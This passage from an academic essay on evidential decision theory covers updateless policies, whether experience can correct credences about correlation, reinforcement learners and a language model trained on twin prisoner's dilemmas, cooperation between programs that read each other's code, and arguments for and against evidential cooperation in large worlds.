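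However, it would want to learn more about which agents the original was correlated with, and would help them based on what it learned. An ordinary follower of EDT who can't redesign herself has less use for this research, because her later self will act on her later correlations. The research is worth doing mainly when it is relevant to both her present and future correlations.

### Sticking to a policy

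An updateless chooser can cooperate even after she has seen what her partner did. Suppose the volunteer and her duplicate each write down a choice, and both write "cooperate". A coin toss then selects one of them, who sees what the other wrote and may change her own answer. If both have a policy of sticking to their answers, each ends up with 2. If both would switch to defecting, each has an even chance of getting 3 or losing 1, which is worth 1 on average.

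Before the toss, the volunteer has good reason to want to be someone who sticks. Let Δ now be the amount by which her having this policy raises her credence that the duplicate has it. Half the time the policy costs her c, and half the time it makes the duplicate more likely to leave her with b, so its value compared with switching is

½ · (Δ · b − c)

With a Δ of 0.9 and the usual stakes, this is 0.85. The condition for sticking is still Δ > c/b, where Δ is the value before the observation.

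If the coin selects her, she sees that the duplicate cooperated. Sticking is then worth 2 and switching is worth 3, so ordinary EDT recommends switching, while updateless choice recommends sticking. However, an updateless chooser does not have to cooperate in every case. If she sees that the duplicate wrote "defect", their reasoning must have differed, so a policy of cooperating anyway would lose her 1 and gain her nothing from a duplicate that thinks as she does.

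Versions of this idea differ over how far back to go. Finnveden's updateless program uses the credences its owner had when she deployed it. Christopher Meacham's Cohesive Decision Theory, as Isaacs and Levinstein describe it, recommends whatever a person would have wanted to bind herself to do at the beginning of her life. Choosing this way also avoids the trouble with the red lights, because before the kidnappers tossed their coin, a policy of paying would have seemed to lose money without changing the 50% chance of torture.

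The objection to updateless choice is that the volunteer knows how the coin landed. She gives up 1 for certain by sticking, and the only reason to do so is that she would have gained if the coin had selected the duplicate, which she knows it didn't. The comment under *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* makes this point about cooperation after observation in general. An updateless chooser has to care about every world that could have been as much as she cares about her own. The commenter allows that sacrificing one's own world for another might be ethical in a very broad sense of altruism, but denies that it is rational.

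An updateless chooser can correctly answer that people with her policy do better on average, and that the volunteer would have endorsed the policy a minute earlier. The volunteer would have signed a binding promise to stick if anyone had offered her one, and ordinary EDT would have recommended signing. But nobody did, and it isn't obvious why she should now act as though she had signed. Her earlier approval depended on not knowing how the coin would land, and people are usually right to abandon a plan when they learn that the circumstances that justified it haven't come about.

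The appeal to averages is also less decisive than it looks, since it counts the outcomes of both tosses equally, and the objector refuses to do that once one of them is known not to have happened. Nor can one argue that every follower of EDT would choose to become updateless if she could, because in Finnveden's example of the two programs, Alice could have deployed an updateless program but preferred one that defects. A follower of ordinary EDT who wants to cooperate after seeing her partner's choice has to commit to it beforehand, while her commitment is still evidence that her partner is making the same one.

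## Whether experience can correct the credences

A chooser who commits herself early is relying on her value of Δ, which she may have misjudged. A bettor who overrates a horse will find out when it loses, but it is less obvious how a player of the giving game could find out that she had overrated how much her choice reveals about her partner's.

### Learning from one's own results

Someone who plays often can keep a record of her own payoffs. Let f₁ be the frequency with which her partners cooperated when she did, and f₂ the frequency with which they cooperated when she defected. On average she has earned b·f₁ − c by cooperating and b·f₂ by defecting, so cooperating has paid better if

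(f₁ − f₂) · b > c

This is EDT's rule for the giving game, with the frequency gap R from her own record in place of Δ.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, argues more generally that learning from experience can lead an agent to EDT. She can't test what would have happened if she had chosen otherwise, but she can follow the law of effect, which means doing whatever has led to high rewards in similar problems. Suppose she has faced Newcomb's problem with a 95% reliable predictor many times, sometimes taking one box and sometimes both. She will have averaged about £950,000 from one box and £51,000 from both, so she will take one box next time. These averages estimate V(A) in Jeffrey's formula, so the procedure leads to EDT. In simulations for *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), simple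 programs that adjust their behaviour to numerical rewards also learned to maximise expected utility in Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's dilemma.

Whether this means that EDT acts on past correlations after all depends largely on which past problems count as similar. In the 120 mixed rounds, for instance, a follower of EDT who could tell the versions of the game apart would compare her present game only with earlier rounds of the same version.

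Her averages will approach her conditional credences if four conditions hold. She has to keep trying both acts, since otherwise f₁ or f₂ stops improving. The recorded rounds have to resemble the present one in everything relevant that she now knows. She also has to be choosing in the same way as before. If she had played a hundred duplicates and tossed a coin each time, R would be about zero, but that would be little evidence about a choice she makes by reasoning. And she must not have started out certain, because no record can change a credence of 0 or 1. Under these conditions, R and Δ converge as she plays more rounds, which corrects a badly chosen Δ.

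### Learners that end up defecting

Some learners nevertheless end up doing what CDT recommends. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that keep a running estimate of the value of each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. A program's policy is the set of probabilities with which it takes each act. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the policy but not which act the program will draw from it.

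Let p be the program's probability of taking only the opaque box. The predictor puts 10 in that box with probability p, and the transparent box holds 5. Taking one box therefore pays 10p on average, and taking both pays 10p + 5. Whatever p is, the program averages 5 more when it takes both boxes, so it lowers p until it always takes both. It then earns 5 per round, when it could have earned 10 by always taking one.

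Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program keeps exploring and its policy settles down, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it includes is among the best acts given that policy. Some programs never settle. Suppose Death can read a traveller's policy and go to whichever city she is more likely to be in. Any clear preference for one city then makes the other safer, so a program that nearly always picks whichever act currently looks best will keep switching between them.

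The same thing happens in the giving game if the partner draws its choice from the same policy. Let p now be the probability of cooperating. With c = 1 and b = 3, cooperating yields 3p − 1 and defecting yields 3p, so the program learns to defect and earns 0, whereas always cooperating would have earned 2.

The result by Bell and colleagues is consistent with Oesterheld's because the two kinds of learner assign values to different things. Bell and colleagues explain that in earlier work the learner usually assigned values to whatever it chose, including whole policies. In the giving game a policy earns 2p per round, so a learner comparing policies finds that p = 0.9 earns 1.8 and p = 0.1 earns 0.2, and it learns to cooperate. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) treats the result by Bell and colleagues as a reason to evaluate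 policies more directly.

One record can support both lessons. Suppose a program plays 1,000 rounds at p = 0.9 and 1,000 at p = 0.1. As with the two towns, cooperating does better overall, but defecting does better within each period. A program that knows its current p is like a resident who knows her town, so EDT would also recommend defecting if the program were only choosing which act to draw. If it were still choosing its policy, its choice could be evidence about its partner's policy, and EDT could recommend cooperating.

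Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor foresees the act itself with fixed accuracy, the programs face an ordinary learning problem and could learn to take one box. They think a predictor who knows only the odds of each choice is more realistic for AI, because a program can choose more or less at random while other people know those odds. The volunteer's duplicate is closer to a predictor of the act, since she expects it to reach the same conclusion she does.

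A language model can learn the same lesson as these simple programs. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 32 versions of a giving game with c = 1 and b = 2. Its partner was always another copy of itself reading the same text. The researchers sampled 16 answers at a time and graded each by the average points it would earn against the other 15. If eight answers cooperate, each cooperator gets about −0.07 and each defector about 1.07. Training made answers with above-average grades more likely.

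This method can never favour cooperation. In a mixed group, defectors always get higher grades than cooperators. Each answer would earn 1 in a group of 16 cooperators and 0 in a group of 16 defectors, but in both cases every answer is average for its group, so training strengthens none of them.

Kimi's opinions shifted too. It became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On 130 test questions about decision theory, 24 of its answers went from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two went the other way. The researchers chose a simple set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. But Kimi hadn't discovered that its copies were less like it than it had thought, because the grades compared answers from the same model at the same stage of training and so didn't reflect the tendency that all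 the copies shared.

People sometimes argue that competition will correct such mistakes, because agents who take one box get richer. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni replies that a follower of CDT can also get rich, by binding itself to take one box whenever doing so will influence the prediction. That seems right, so we can't tell which theory is better from wealth alone. Agents who can't bind themselves in time may do worse under CDT, but whether this matters for selection depends on how often they meet such problems and whether selection rewards single acts or whole policies.

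### The act not taken

All these learners try both acts many times, but what they learn can still depend on when they try them. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe a learner that considers many hypotheses, each recommending an act and promising a reward. The hypotheses bid against each other at an auction, and the winner chooses the learner's act. The winner pays the amount it promised and keeps the reward the learner actually receives, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money.

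This method does not use rewards for acts the agent didn't take, and one of the paper's examples shows why. An agent can choose a safe option, which gives a reward of 0.5, or a risky option, which gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option and 0 otherwise. The agent seems to miss a reward of 1 whenever it chooses the safe option, but it gets 0 whenever it chooses the risky one. An agent that tried to make up for the missed rewards would do worse than one that considered only the rewards it received.

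These learners learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. When two of them play a prisoner's dilemma against each other, however, they can settle into almost any pattern that gives each more than it could guarantee for itself. One pair may nearly always cooperate while another nearly always defects, even though both have learned from experience and meet the same standard of rationality. In the cooperative pair, a hypothesis that defecting yields 2.5 has to fail its tests, which can happen only if the tests tend to occur in rounds when the other player defects too. In the defecting pair, a hypothesis that cooperating yields 1.5 fails because its tests tend to occur in rounds when the other player defects.

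The difficulty is worse when an agent rarely or never tries one of the acts, because each choice tests only one of the two conditional credences behind Δ. Two players might face the same kind of partner and both think he has a 5% chance of cooperating if they defect. One thinks the chance would rise to 30% if she cooperated, and the other thinks it would stay at 5%, so their values of Δ are 0.25 and 0. At the usual stakes both defect, and after a thousand rounds they can still agree about every result. If b then rises from 3 to 5, the threshold falls to 1/5, and under EDT the first should cooperate and the second should not.

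An overestimate can survive in the same way. A woman whose Δ is 0.9 cooperates every time and expects her partner to do so 95% of the time. If he is generous and always cooperates, his behaviour will seem to support her view, and she will never discover that he would have cooperated even if she had defected.

In these examples, the players could find out more by varying what they do. That may not be possible when the uncertainty is about mathematics. In the earlier example, two identical calculators work out 4,871 × 369. Someone who hasn't done the calculation and imagines that one of them will show 1,797,398 will expect the other to show it as well. Someone who knows that the product is 1,797,399 and imagines the same display will assume that the first calculator is broken and expect the second to show the right answer. They can compare notes and agree about the product and both calculators,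 but they can't use arithmetic to find out what would have followed if the product had been different.

A computer program that has to choose between cooperating and defecting is in a similar position. Its code determines what it will do, just as the numbers determine the product, but it doesn't know the result until it has finished deliberating. Until then, it can sensibly suppose that it cooperates, or that it defects, and estimate what another program will do in each case. One of the two suppositions will turn out to have been mathematically impossible, so nothing will ever test the credence that was conditional on it.

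Such credences needn't be arbitrary. The program will form them with the same general methods it uses for questions whose answers it later learns, such as what other programs will output, and it can drop a method that keeps getting those answers wrong. But two programs could use different methods that do equally well on all the tested questions and still disagree about the others. Testing puts some pressure on programs to think alike, though nobody knows how much.

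### A commitment that nobody makes

Suppose Alice and Bob are programs of this kind. Each can read the other's code, but neither can run the other to see what it does, because they are equally complex and might get stuck simulating each other. Alice is considering whether to add to her code a commitment to cooperate with Bob. She expects that they will both defect if she doesn't.

She looks for patterns in Bob's code that she has seen in other programs, and concludes that there is only a 20% chance that he would cooperate if she committed herself. With c = 1 and b = 3, committing is worth 0.2 × 3 − 1 = −0.4, so she doesn't do it. Bob, using different methods, puts the chance at 90%, which would make the commitment worth 1.7 to her. He is surprised that she hasn't made it, and he defects.

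Both get 0, although they might have had 2 each. Neither made a false prediction. They disagreed only about what Bob would do if Alice committed, and she didn't. They could repeat this with many other partners and never have a reason to change their methods.

An engineer with enough computing power could paste the commitment into a copy of Alice's code and see what Bob did when he read it. This would settle the disagreement, because Bob would be responding to the code. The experiment would be useless if Bob's choice were correlated with Alice's but he didn't respond to her code. Changing her code would then leave his reasoning unchanged, so the experiment would find no dependence even between perfect copies.

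### Talking, experimenting and proving

Talking does not by itself solve Alice and Bob's problem. If Alice sends the message "Promise to pay and I will pay too," Bob knows for certain that her program produces this sentence. He still has to judge what it would do if he promised and what it would do if he didn't, using the same methods that caused the problem. People usually understand one another's offers because they have similar minds and learned to use language together. Partners who meet repeatedly can also see which promises the other keeps. Two programs with very different histories that will meet only once have neither advantage.

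Alice could instead cooperate at random now and then to see what happens. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows why a learner might need to do this. The learner in its example forms beliefs through a market of simple betting programs, where programs that predict well gain money and influence. The learner can take either $5 or $10. A rich program bets that taking the $10 would be worth nothing. The bet is void if the learner takes the $5, so the program loses no money and the learner can go on taking $5 forever. If the learner sometimes takes the $10 at random, the bet is settled and the learner discovers its mistake.

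Garrabrant objects that random choices can be disastrous and may differ from deliberate ones in ways that matter. Suppose a learner nearly always cooperates with a partner who is trying to imitate it. The partner can predict what the learner usually does but not when it will experiment. When the learner defects at random, it therefore gets 3 instead of 2 and concludes that defecting is better. As it defects more often, the partner learns to expect this and defects too. Both now get 0, but the learner would lose 1 by cooperating at random, so it sees no reason to change back.

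The experiments correctly showed that the learner's random acts gave it no evidence about its partner, but they left open whether its deliberate choices did. Bell and colleagues describe a similar problem with driverless cars. If a car chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully, other drivers don't know whether it is being careful that day, and careful driving may look like a good policy. But once every car of that type is known to be cautious, people start cutting in front of it. Random exploration is more informative when the other party can foresee random acts as well as deliberate ones. In one of Garrabrant's examples, a predictor that can do this rewards or punishes random acts just as it would deliberate ones, so the learner draws the right lesson from them.

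Alice and Bob could avoid experiments by each adopting a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. If the programs are suitably designed, each can find such a proof, and both cooperate. Neither Alice nor Bob has to estimate Δ at that stage. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that followers of CDT can use such programs too, since each program reads the other and responds to what it finds.

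But Alice first has to decide whether to adopt the program. She will want to know how likely Bob is to adopt one that works with hers, and whether her adopting the program is evidence that he will, which brings back the original disagreement. Proofs also have limits for judging ordinary acts. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat notes that a learner who makes proper use of what it has already proved can escape the trap with the $5 and the $10. He adds that the method is meant for problems in which the learner can't prove what each act will lead to.

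### Pooling what two agents have learned

Alice and Bob might also disagree about somebody else. Suppose they are on the same side and deciding together whether to pay Carol. Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that Carol will pay them if they pay her and a 20% chance if they don't. Bob puts the chances at 50% and 40%. Their values of Δ are 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.35. That is just above the threshold of 1/3, but it would be odd to base the decision on the average when one value may come from much better methods than the other.

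Alice and Bob could instead test their methods by predicting the outputs of a thousand other programs. If Alice is right much more often, they have a reason to prefer her estimate for Carol. They could go further and combine all their methods and observations in one learner from the start, which would compare the methods with each other and keep those that work best. This would take more resources, but it would prevent a method from looking good only because it was compared with weak ones.

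This seems the most reasonable of the remedies. It depends on the assumption that methods which have worked on questions with known answers will also work on questions without them, so it doesn't require observing what Carol would have done if they had chosen differently. People rely on similar assumptions whenever they apply old experience to a new case. But the assumption could be false, since success at predicting what programs do may not carry over to judging what they would have done.

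Learning more can also destroy the evidence that Alice and Bob want to use. If they study Carol's program long enough, they may work out what she will do, and then Δ is zero. Sometimes they may be unable to learn a useful method without also learning the fact that makes it useless for this decision. Pooling also requires them to share what they know, which they can't do with an agent they will never meet.

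### Two senses of "subjective"

When defenders of EDT call Δ subjective, they may mean only that it belongs to a particular person. The confidence of Ahmed's bettor in Red Cadeaux is subjective in this sense, since somebody else could reasonably have been less confident. But the horse either wins or loses, and if a bettor is wildly overconfident about many horses, his losses will show it. In a stronger sense, a credence is subjective if no fact could be used to check it. Alice's 20% may be subjective in this sense if the only way to test it is to suppose something mathematically impossible.

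Defending EDT against the charge that it bases choices on past correlations requires only the first sense. This defence allows a chooser's credences to differ from recorded frequencies without implying that all credences are equally good. If it did imply that, it would leave no grounds for criticising the person who throws away her watch in the hope of learning that she is rich.

Many values of Δ are subjective only in the first sense. The two volunteers who put the chance of shared reasoning at 90% and 30% would expect duplicates to match their originals 95% and 65% of the time. Suppose the inventor runs the machine for twenty other people, ten who cooperate and ten who defect, and nineteen of the duplicates match their originals. That result is about 190 times as likely on the first estimate as on the second. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely should then be over 99%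 confident in the higher one.

None of the twenty found out what their duplicate would have done if they had chosen differently, but together they tested both halves of Δ, because some cooperated and others defected. Their results help a new volunteer as long as she has no reason to think the cooperators' duplicates differed in kind from the defectors'. She has to judge which cases are like hers, but she has plenty of evidence to use.

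Alice and Bob have much less evidence. If no other programs closely resemble them, both could weigh their evidence carefully and still reach different values of Δ, with nothing to show that either had made a mistake.

A causal theorist also relies on conditionals that nobody will test when she asks what would have happened if she had acted differently. In the giving game, she doesn't need to estimate them, because she would defect whatever they were. But an EDT follower's choice can depend on the one credence that her decision will leave untested.

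## Cooperation with agents who cannot be observed

A player of the giving game can find out afterwards what her partner did. But some agents may be so far away that nobody here will ever learn anything about their choices, so a follower of EDT has to rely entirely on her credences. A proposal called evidential cooperation in large worlds holds that she may still have reason to cooperate with them.

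The universe probably extends far beyond the region we can observe. If it is large enough, it contains many other civilisations, and some of their members think about decisions much as people here do. We and these distant agents cannot affect each other. But if a person's decision to promote the distant agents' values is evidence that some of them will promote hers, EDT may recommend doing so.

### Oesterheld's argument

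*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts from a game for twenty people, adapted from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Each player receives the same letter and answers C or D without consulting the others. Answering C gives each of the other nineteen players $2, and answering D gives the player $5. Everyone gets $38 if all answer C and $5 if all answer D. Each player also reads in the letter that the players think in similar ways about strange problems like this one.

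With several partners, the expected benefits add up. If a player has the same Δ for each of the other nineteen, then

V(C) − V(D) = 19 × 2 × Δ − 5

so under EDT she should answer C if Δ is above about 0.13. With only one partner, answering C could never be worthwhile, because even a certain $2 would not make up for losing $5.

Oesterheld argues that people are already playing a game like this with distant agents:

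1. The universe probably contains a vast number of agents whom we can neither observe nor influence.
2. Some of them make decisions in ways similar to ours, so our cooperating is evidence that they cooperate too.
3. Many of these agents have different values from ours, and some care about what happens in our part of the universe.
4. We can sometimes do a lot for their values at little cost to our own, and they can sometimes do the same for ours.
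5. So we should help their values when the help we can then expect for our own is worth more than the cost.

Agents can benefit from cooperating without sending each other anything. Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering is left. She can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 by her own values, or help build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value such things. Far away, someone who cares mainly about art lives in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of misery, which she could relieve with little effort. If each helps bring about what the other values, both do better by their own values.

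This works only if the agents care about what happens in the world regardless of where it happens. Nguyen and Aldred point out in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of replies to common objections, that nobody here can help a distant agent who just wants to eat ice cream.

Oesterheld argues that agents who reason alike can still want different things, and so can have something to trade, because a decision theory tells agents how to pursue their goals, whatever those goals are. Twenty sadists playing Hofstadter's game for hours of torture instead of dollars would have the same reason to cooperate as players who want money.

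Oesterheld uses "correlation" to mean a relation between credences. He says decisions can sensibly be called correlated only if probabilities are degrees of belief. If two similar agents made the same choice every time, a record of their choices would show no correlation, because neither agent's choice would ever vary. Yet someone who saw one of them cooperate would become more confident that the other does. The objection that cooperators rely on past correlations therefore doesn't apply to his argument, but he also can't cite a record of past choices to support it. His condition for cooperating in a two-player game is the familiar rule Δ > c/b in different notation.

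### Many agents and a small Δ

Oesterheld doesn't expect a typical distant agent to be much like us. He allows that 99.99% of agents may be entirely uncorrelated with us, and supposes that this leaves a billion others. If a person's cooperation makes each of the billion 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, she should expect ten million more cooperators. Suppose that each of them provides a benefit of b by her values, and that cooperating costs her c. Then

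V(cooperate) − V(defect) = 1,000,000,000 × 0.01 × b − c = 10,000,000b − c

Even if b were only a millionth of c, the expected benefit would be ten times the cost.

Oesterheld argues that this case differs from Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for money and promises an astronomical reward that will almost certainly never arrive. He says a large number of extra cooperators is very likely if the billion agents' decisions are mostly independent of one another. Nguyen and Aldred agree. They think the comparison would be fair if a person had a small chance of influencing everyone and a large chance of influencing nobody, but they doubt that people should believe this unless they are already very confident in CDT.

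Someone could also arrive at that belief by being unsure whether Huttegger is right that deliberation removes the dependence between similar reasoners. If he is right, deliberation presumably removes it in every case, so her uncertainty applies to all billion agents at once. Her expected number of extra cooperators could still be ten million, but she could no longer be nearly certain of getting any.

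The calculation also leaves out distant agents who share her values. If she cooperates, that is evidence that they will make the same sacrifice, and she has to count their sacrifices as losses because she cares about what they would otherwise have achieved. Let N(same) be the number of agents who share her values and N(other) the number who don't, with Δ(same) and Δ(other) as her values of Δ for an agent of each kind. Suppose that each cooperator gives up c by its own values to provide b to the other group's. Her own sacrifice is negligible beside the rest, so she should cooperate if

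N(other) · Δ(other) · b > N(same) · Δ(same) · c

A larger universe multiplies both sides by the same factor, so it doesn't strengthen the case for cooperating.

Suppose there are a million agents in each group, with c = 1 and b = 3. If Δ(same) is 0.5 and Δ(other) is 0.01, cooperating brings an expected benefit of 30,000 and an expected loss of 500,000. Cooperation would be worthwhile only if Δ(other) were above 1/6.

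Her expected benefit might not rise even if agents with other values outnumbered those with hers by a hundred to one. Suppose the agents with other values are divided equally among a hundred value systems, and each cooperator helps one value system other than its own, chosen at random. Only one in a hundred of their gifts then benefits her values, so the expected benefit is again 30,000. She would do better if cooperators chose acts that many value systems welcome, such as preventing wars.

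In his worked example, Oesterheld assumes that every agent has different goals, so the losses don't arise. Elsewhere he asks whether cooperators would form clusters, and notes that this matters especially if correlations are strongest among agents with the same values.

### Treutlein's model of the trade

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, includes these losses. Each agent has a type, which covers its values and its circumstances, and is uncertain about the types of the others. The benefits that different agents provide simply add up. Let p(t′ | t) be the credence of an agent of type t that any other given agent is of type t′. When there are many agents, a compromise is good for type t if

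Σ p(t′ | t) · (gain from an agent of type t′) > p(t | t) · (loss from an agent of type t)

where the sum runs over all the other types. With two types and the usual stakes, an agent has to be more than 25% confident that another agent is of the other type. If she is certain that everyone is of her own type, she has nobody to trade with. Treutlein argues that doubts about whether other agents reason similarly enough can be included in the same credences.

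The gains can shrink quickly as these credences fall. Suppose each agent divides its resources between the two types' values, and the benefit to each set of values grows with the square root of the resources it receives. If agents of each type are 50% confident that another agent is of the other type, the best symmetrical deal raises everyone's expected utility by 41%. At 25% confidence, the gain is about 5%, and at 10% it is 0.6%. The gain falls this quickly because the agents expect fewer useful partners and each partner gives less. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease", and finds that the gains fall more slowly if benefits grow with the logarithm of resources.

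The agents also have to choose the same deal without talking to each other. Oesterheld suggests everyone maximise the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' utilities, and favours setting the weights by putting the utilities on a common scale. Treutlein agrees that everyone must maximise the same weighted sum to get the full gains, but objects that Oesterheld's way of choosing the weights can leave some agents worse off than they would be without a deal. Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the agents' gains over what they would get without a deal. Distant agents might arrive at it independently, because it follows from a few plausible axioms.

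It isn't clear, however, what they would get without a deal. In an example from Nguyen and Aldred, an agent can spend $1 to give us $10, keep the dollar and still give us $1, or keep the dollar and give us nothing. We might see the second option as the default, while the agent might see the third as the default. The two sides would then measure their gains from different starting points. Treutlein shows that some agents can sometimes do better by leaving the general compromise and making one among themselves.

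Treutlein uses dependency equilibria, an idea from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, to describe agents who treat their choices as evidence. A dependency equilibrium is a set of credences about everyone's choices in which each act a player might perform has the highest expected utility conditional on her performing it. Suppose that in the giving game the credence that both players cooperate is 1 − ε and the credence that both defect is ε, where ε is very small. Cooperating then has an expected utility of 2 and defecting 0. As ε shrinks to zero, only cooperating, the better act, keeps positive credence, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

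But mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium. If the players' choices are independent and each is almost certain to defect, cooperating is worth about −1 and defecting about 0. Treutlein proves that any outcome that improves on a Nash equilibrium for some players without harming the others is a dependency equilibrium. This shows that credences favourable to cooperation can be consistent, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to hold them instead of credences that favour defection. The model also assumes that all agents start from the same prior credences, whereas Alice and Bob had different methods for judging each other's code. Treutlein leaves relaxing this assumption to future work.

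### Whether those who reason alike also want the same things

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that the proposal should guide humans or early AI systems, or probably even advanced superintelligences. DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't.

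If so, Δ(same) is much larger than Δ(other). If it is fifty times larger and the two groups are the same size, cooperation is worthwhile only if the help provides more than fifty times what the helper gives up. The woman who could provide 100 by giving up 1 should still help, but such opportunities may be rare.

Jim Buhler's June 2023 essay, *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, gives reasons to expect a gap of this kind. According to Buhler, if two agents' decisions are linked, the most likely explanation is a shared origin, such as common genes or experiences. In the same way, two animals that look and behave exactly alike are probably related, although unrelated species sometimes evolve the same features. Since genes and experiences also influence what an agent values, the agents whose decisions are linked to a person's will tend to share her values. Buhler has since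 said that the essay may not reflect his current views, and that an earlier piece by DiGiovanni makes the same case better.

Buhler imagines that Alice, after lunch, plays one prisoner's dilemma against her pre-lunch self and another against a randomly chosen alien who accepts the case for this sort of cooperation. Her decision is surely more likely to be linked to her earlier self's than to the alien's. This is convincing for one opponent of each kind, but Alice's choice depends on totals over all agents, and she doesn't know how many of each kind there are.

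Buhler also argues that these links are fragile. Sharing a decision theory isn't enough to link two agents' decisions, as with two strangers who both follow EDT. Alice might react differently to the same argument depending on her mood or on who presented it, so even her own decisions on two different days might not be linked. This is a good reason to lower Δ(other), but also a reason to lower Δ(same). If both fall by the same factor, EDT's recommendation stays the same. Fragility matters if it weakens links between agents with different values more than links between agents with the same values, and the argument from shared origins gives some reason to think it does.

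Oesterheld's point that decision theories are compatible with any goals shows that agents with different values can reason alike, but not that they do so as often as agents with the same values. He accepts that values and ways of deciding may be correlated, but thinks it very unlikely that the correlation is strong enough to make much difference. He mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who both think that non-causal considerations matter to decisions but have very different values. However, they belong to the same species and have read some of the same arguments, so their agreement is weak evidence about agents with a completely separate history.

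Alice would also have to find out what her distant partners value and how common each set of values is among them. Buhler thinks this would take impossibly detailed simulations, and that if she acts on guesses, she is more likely to waste resources than to gain anything. Until someone finds solid evidence otherwise, Buhler recommends assuming that the proposal makes no practical difference.

### Replies from supporters

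Distant agents presumably face very different choices from ours, so it is hard to say which of their acts would match one of ours. Nguyen and Aldred reply that nearly all of them might have one option in common, which is to commit to benefiting the combined values of the agents they cooperate with in this way. Two agents could match in making this commitment even if they had to carry it out by completely different means. That would deal with the difference in options, provided such commitments are possible and the agents decide for similar reasons whether to make them. It wouldn't answer DiGiovanni, because agents who share a person's values might also be much more likely to match her in making the commitment.

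Nguyen and Aldred accept that reasoners may fall into separate clusters, with no dependence between clusters. They hope that the values within a cluster will still roughly represent those of a larger group that is easier to study, such as all civilisations that evolved naturally. The argument from shared origins directly challenges this hope. For now, they recommend acts that would benefit a wide range of values without giving up much of one's own, such as taking a more pluralistic view of morality or making future AI systems cooperative.

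They also consider the worry that our choices may be evidence about agents so strange that we can't tell whether the overall result is good or bad. They reply that if our choices are such evidence, ignoring the proposal doesn't change that. This is correct, but it isn't a reason to help. They acknowledge that someone may be unwilling to assign any sharp probability to how her acts bear on another agent's behaviour.

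Distant agents may also know something about us. Nguyen and Aldred suggest that distant superintelligences might already know everything we do, in which case their Δ for us would be zero.

### How much the evidence can settle

The critics rely on credences too. Buhler argues from shared origins for a low Δ(other), and DiGiovanni compares Δ(other) with Δ(same). A causal theorist can ignore both quantities, but a follower of EDT needs some view about them, whether they help or refuse. The proposal's weakness is therefore that there is little evidence to fix these credences, not that it uses them.

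Researchers can gather some relevant evidence by studying whether people with very different values reason in the same way about giving games, and evolutionary theory may indicate which values are common among intelligent species. Oesterheld points out that probability theory also imposes a limit. If n agents each cooperate or defect, the average covariance between pairs of them (a measure of how far two choices tend to go together) can't be below −1/(4(n − 1)). For a billion agents, this lower limit is practically zero, so they can't on average be strongly inclined to do the opposite of one another. But the upper limit is 1/4, so their choices could still be anything from independent to in perfect agreement.

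Two reasonable people can therefore disagree widely. Suppose Ann and Beth both put Δ(same) at 0.5 and think the two groups are the same size. Ann expects careful reasoners to reach the same conclusion whatever they value, and puts Δ(other) at 0.3. Beth is persuaded by Buhler and puts it at 0.02. At the usual stakes the threshold is 1/6, so under EDT Ann should help and Beth should not. Unlike the volunteers with the duplicating machine, Ann and Beth have no trials to learn from and will never find out whether any distant agent helped.

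If the help were worth 100 times what the helper gives up, the threshold would fall to 0.005, and both of them should help. But they would have to know what the distant agents value to tell that any act was worth that much to those agents.
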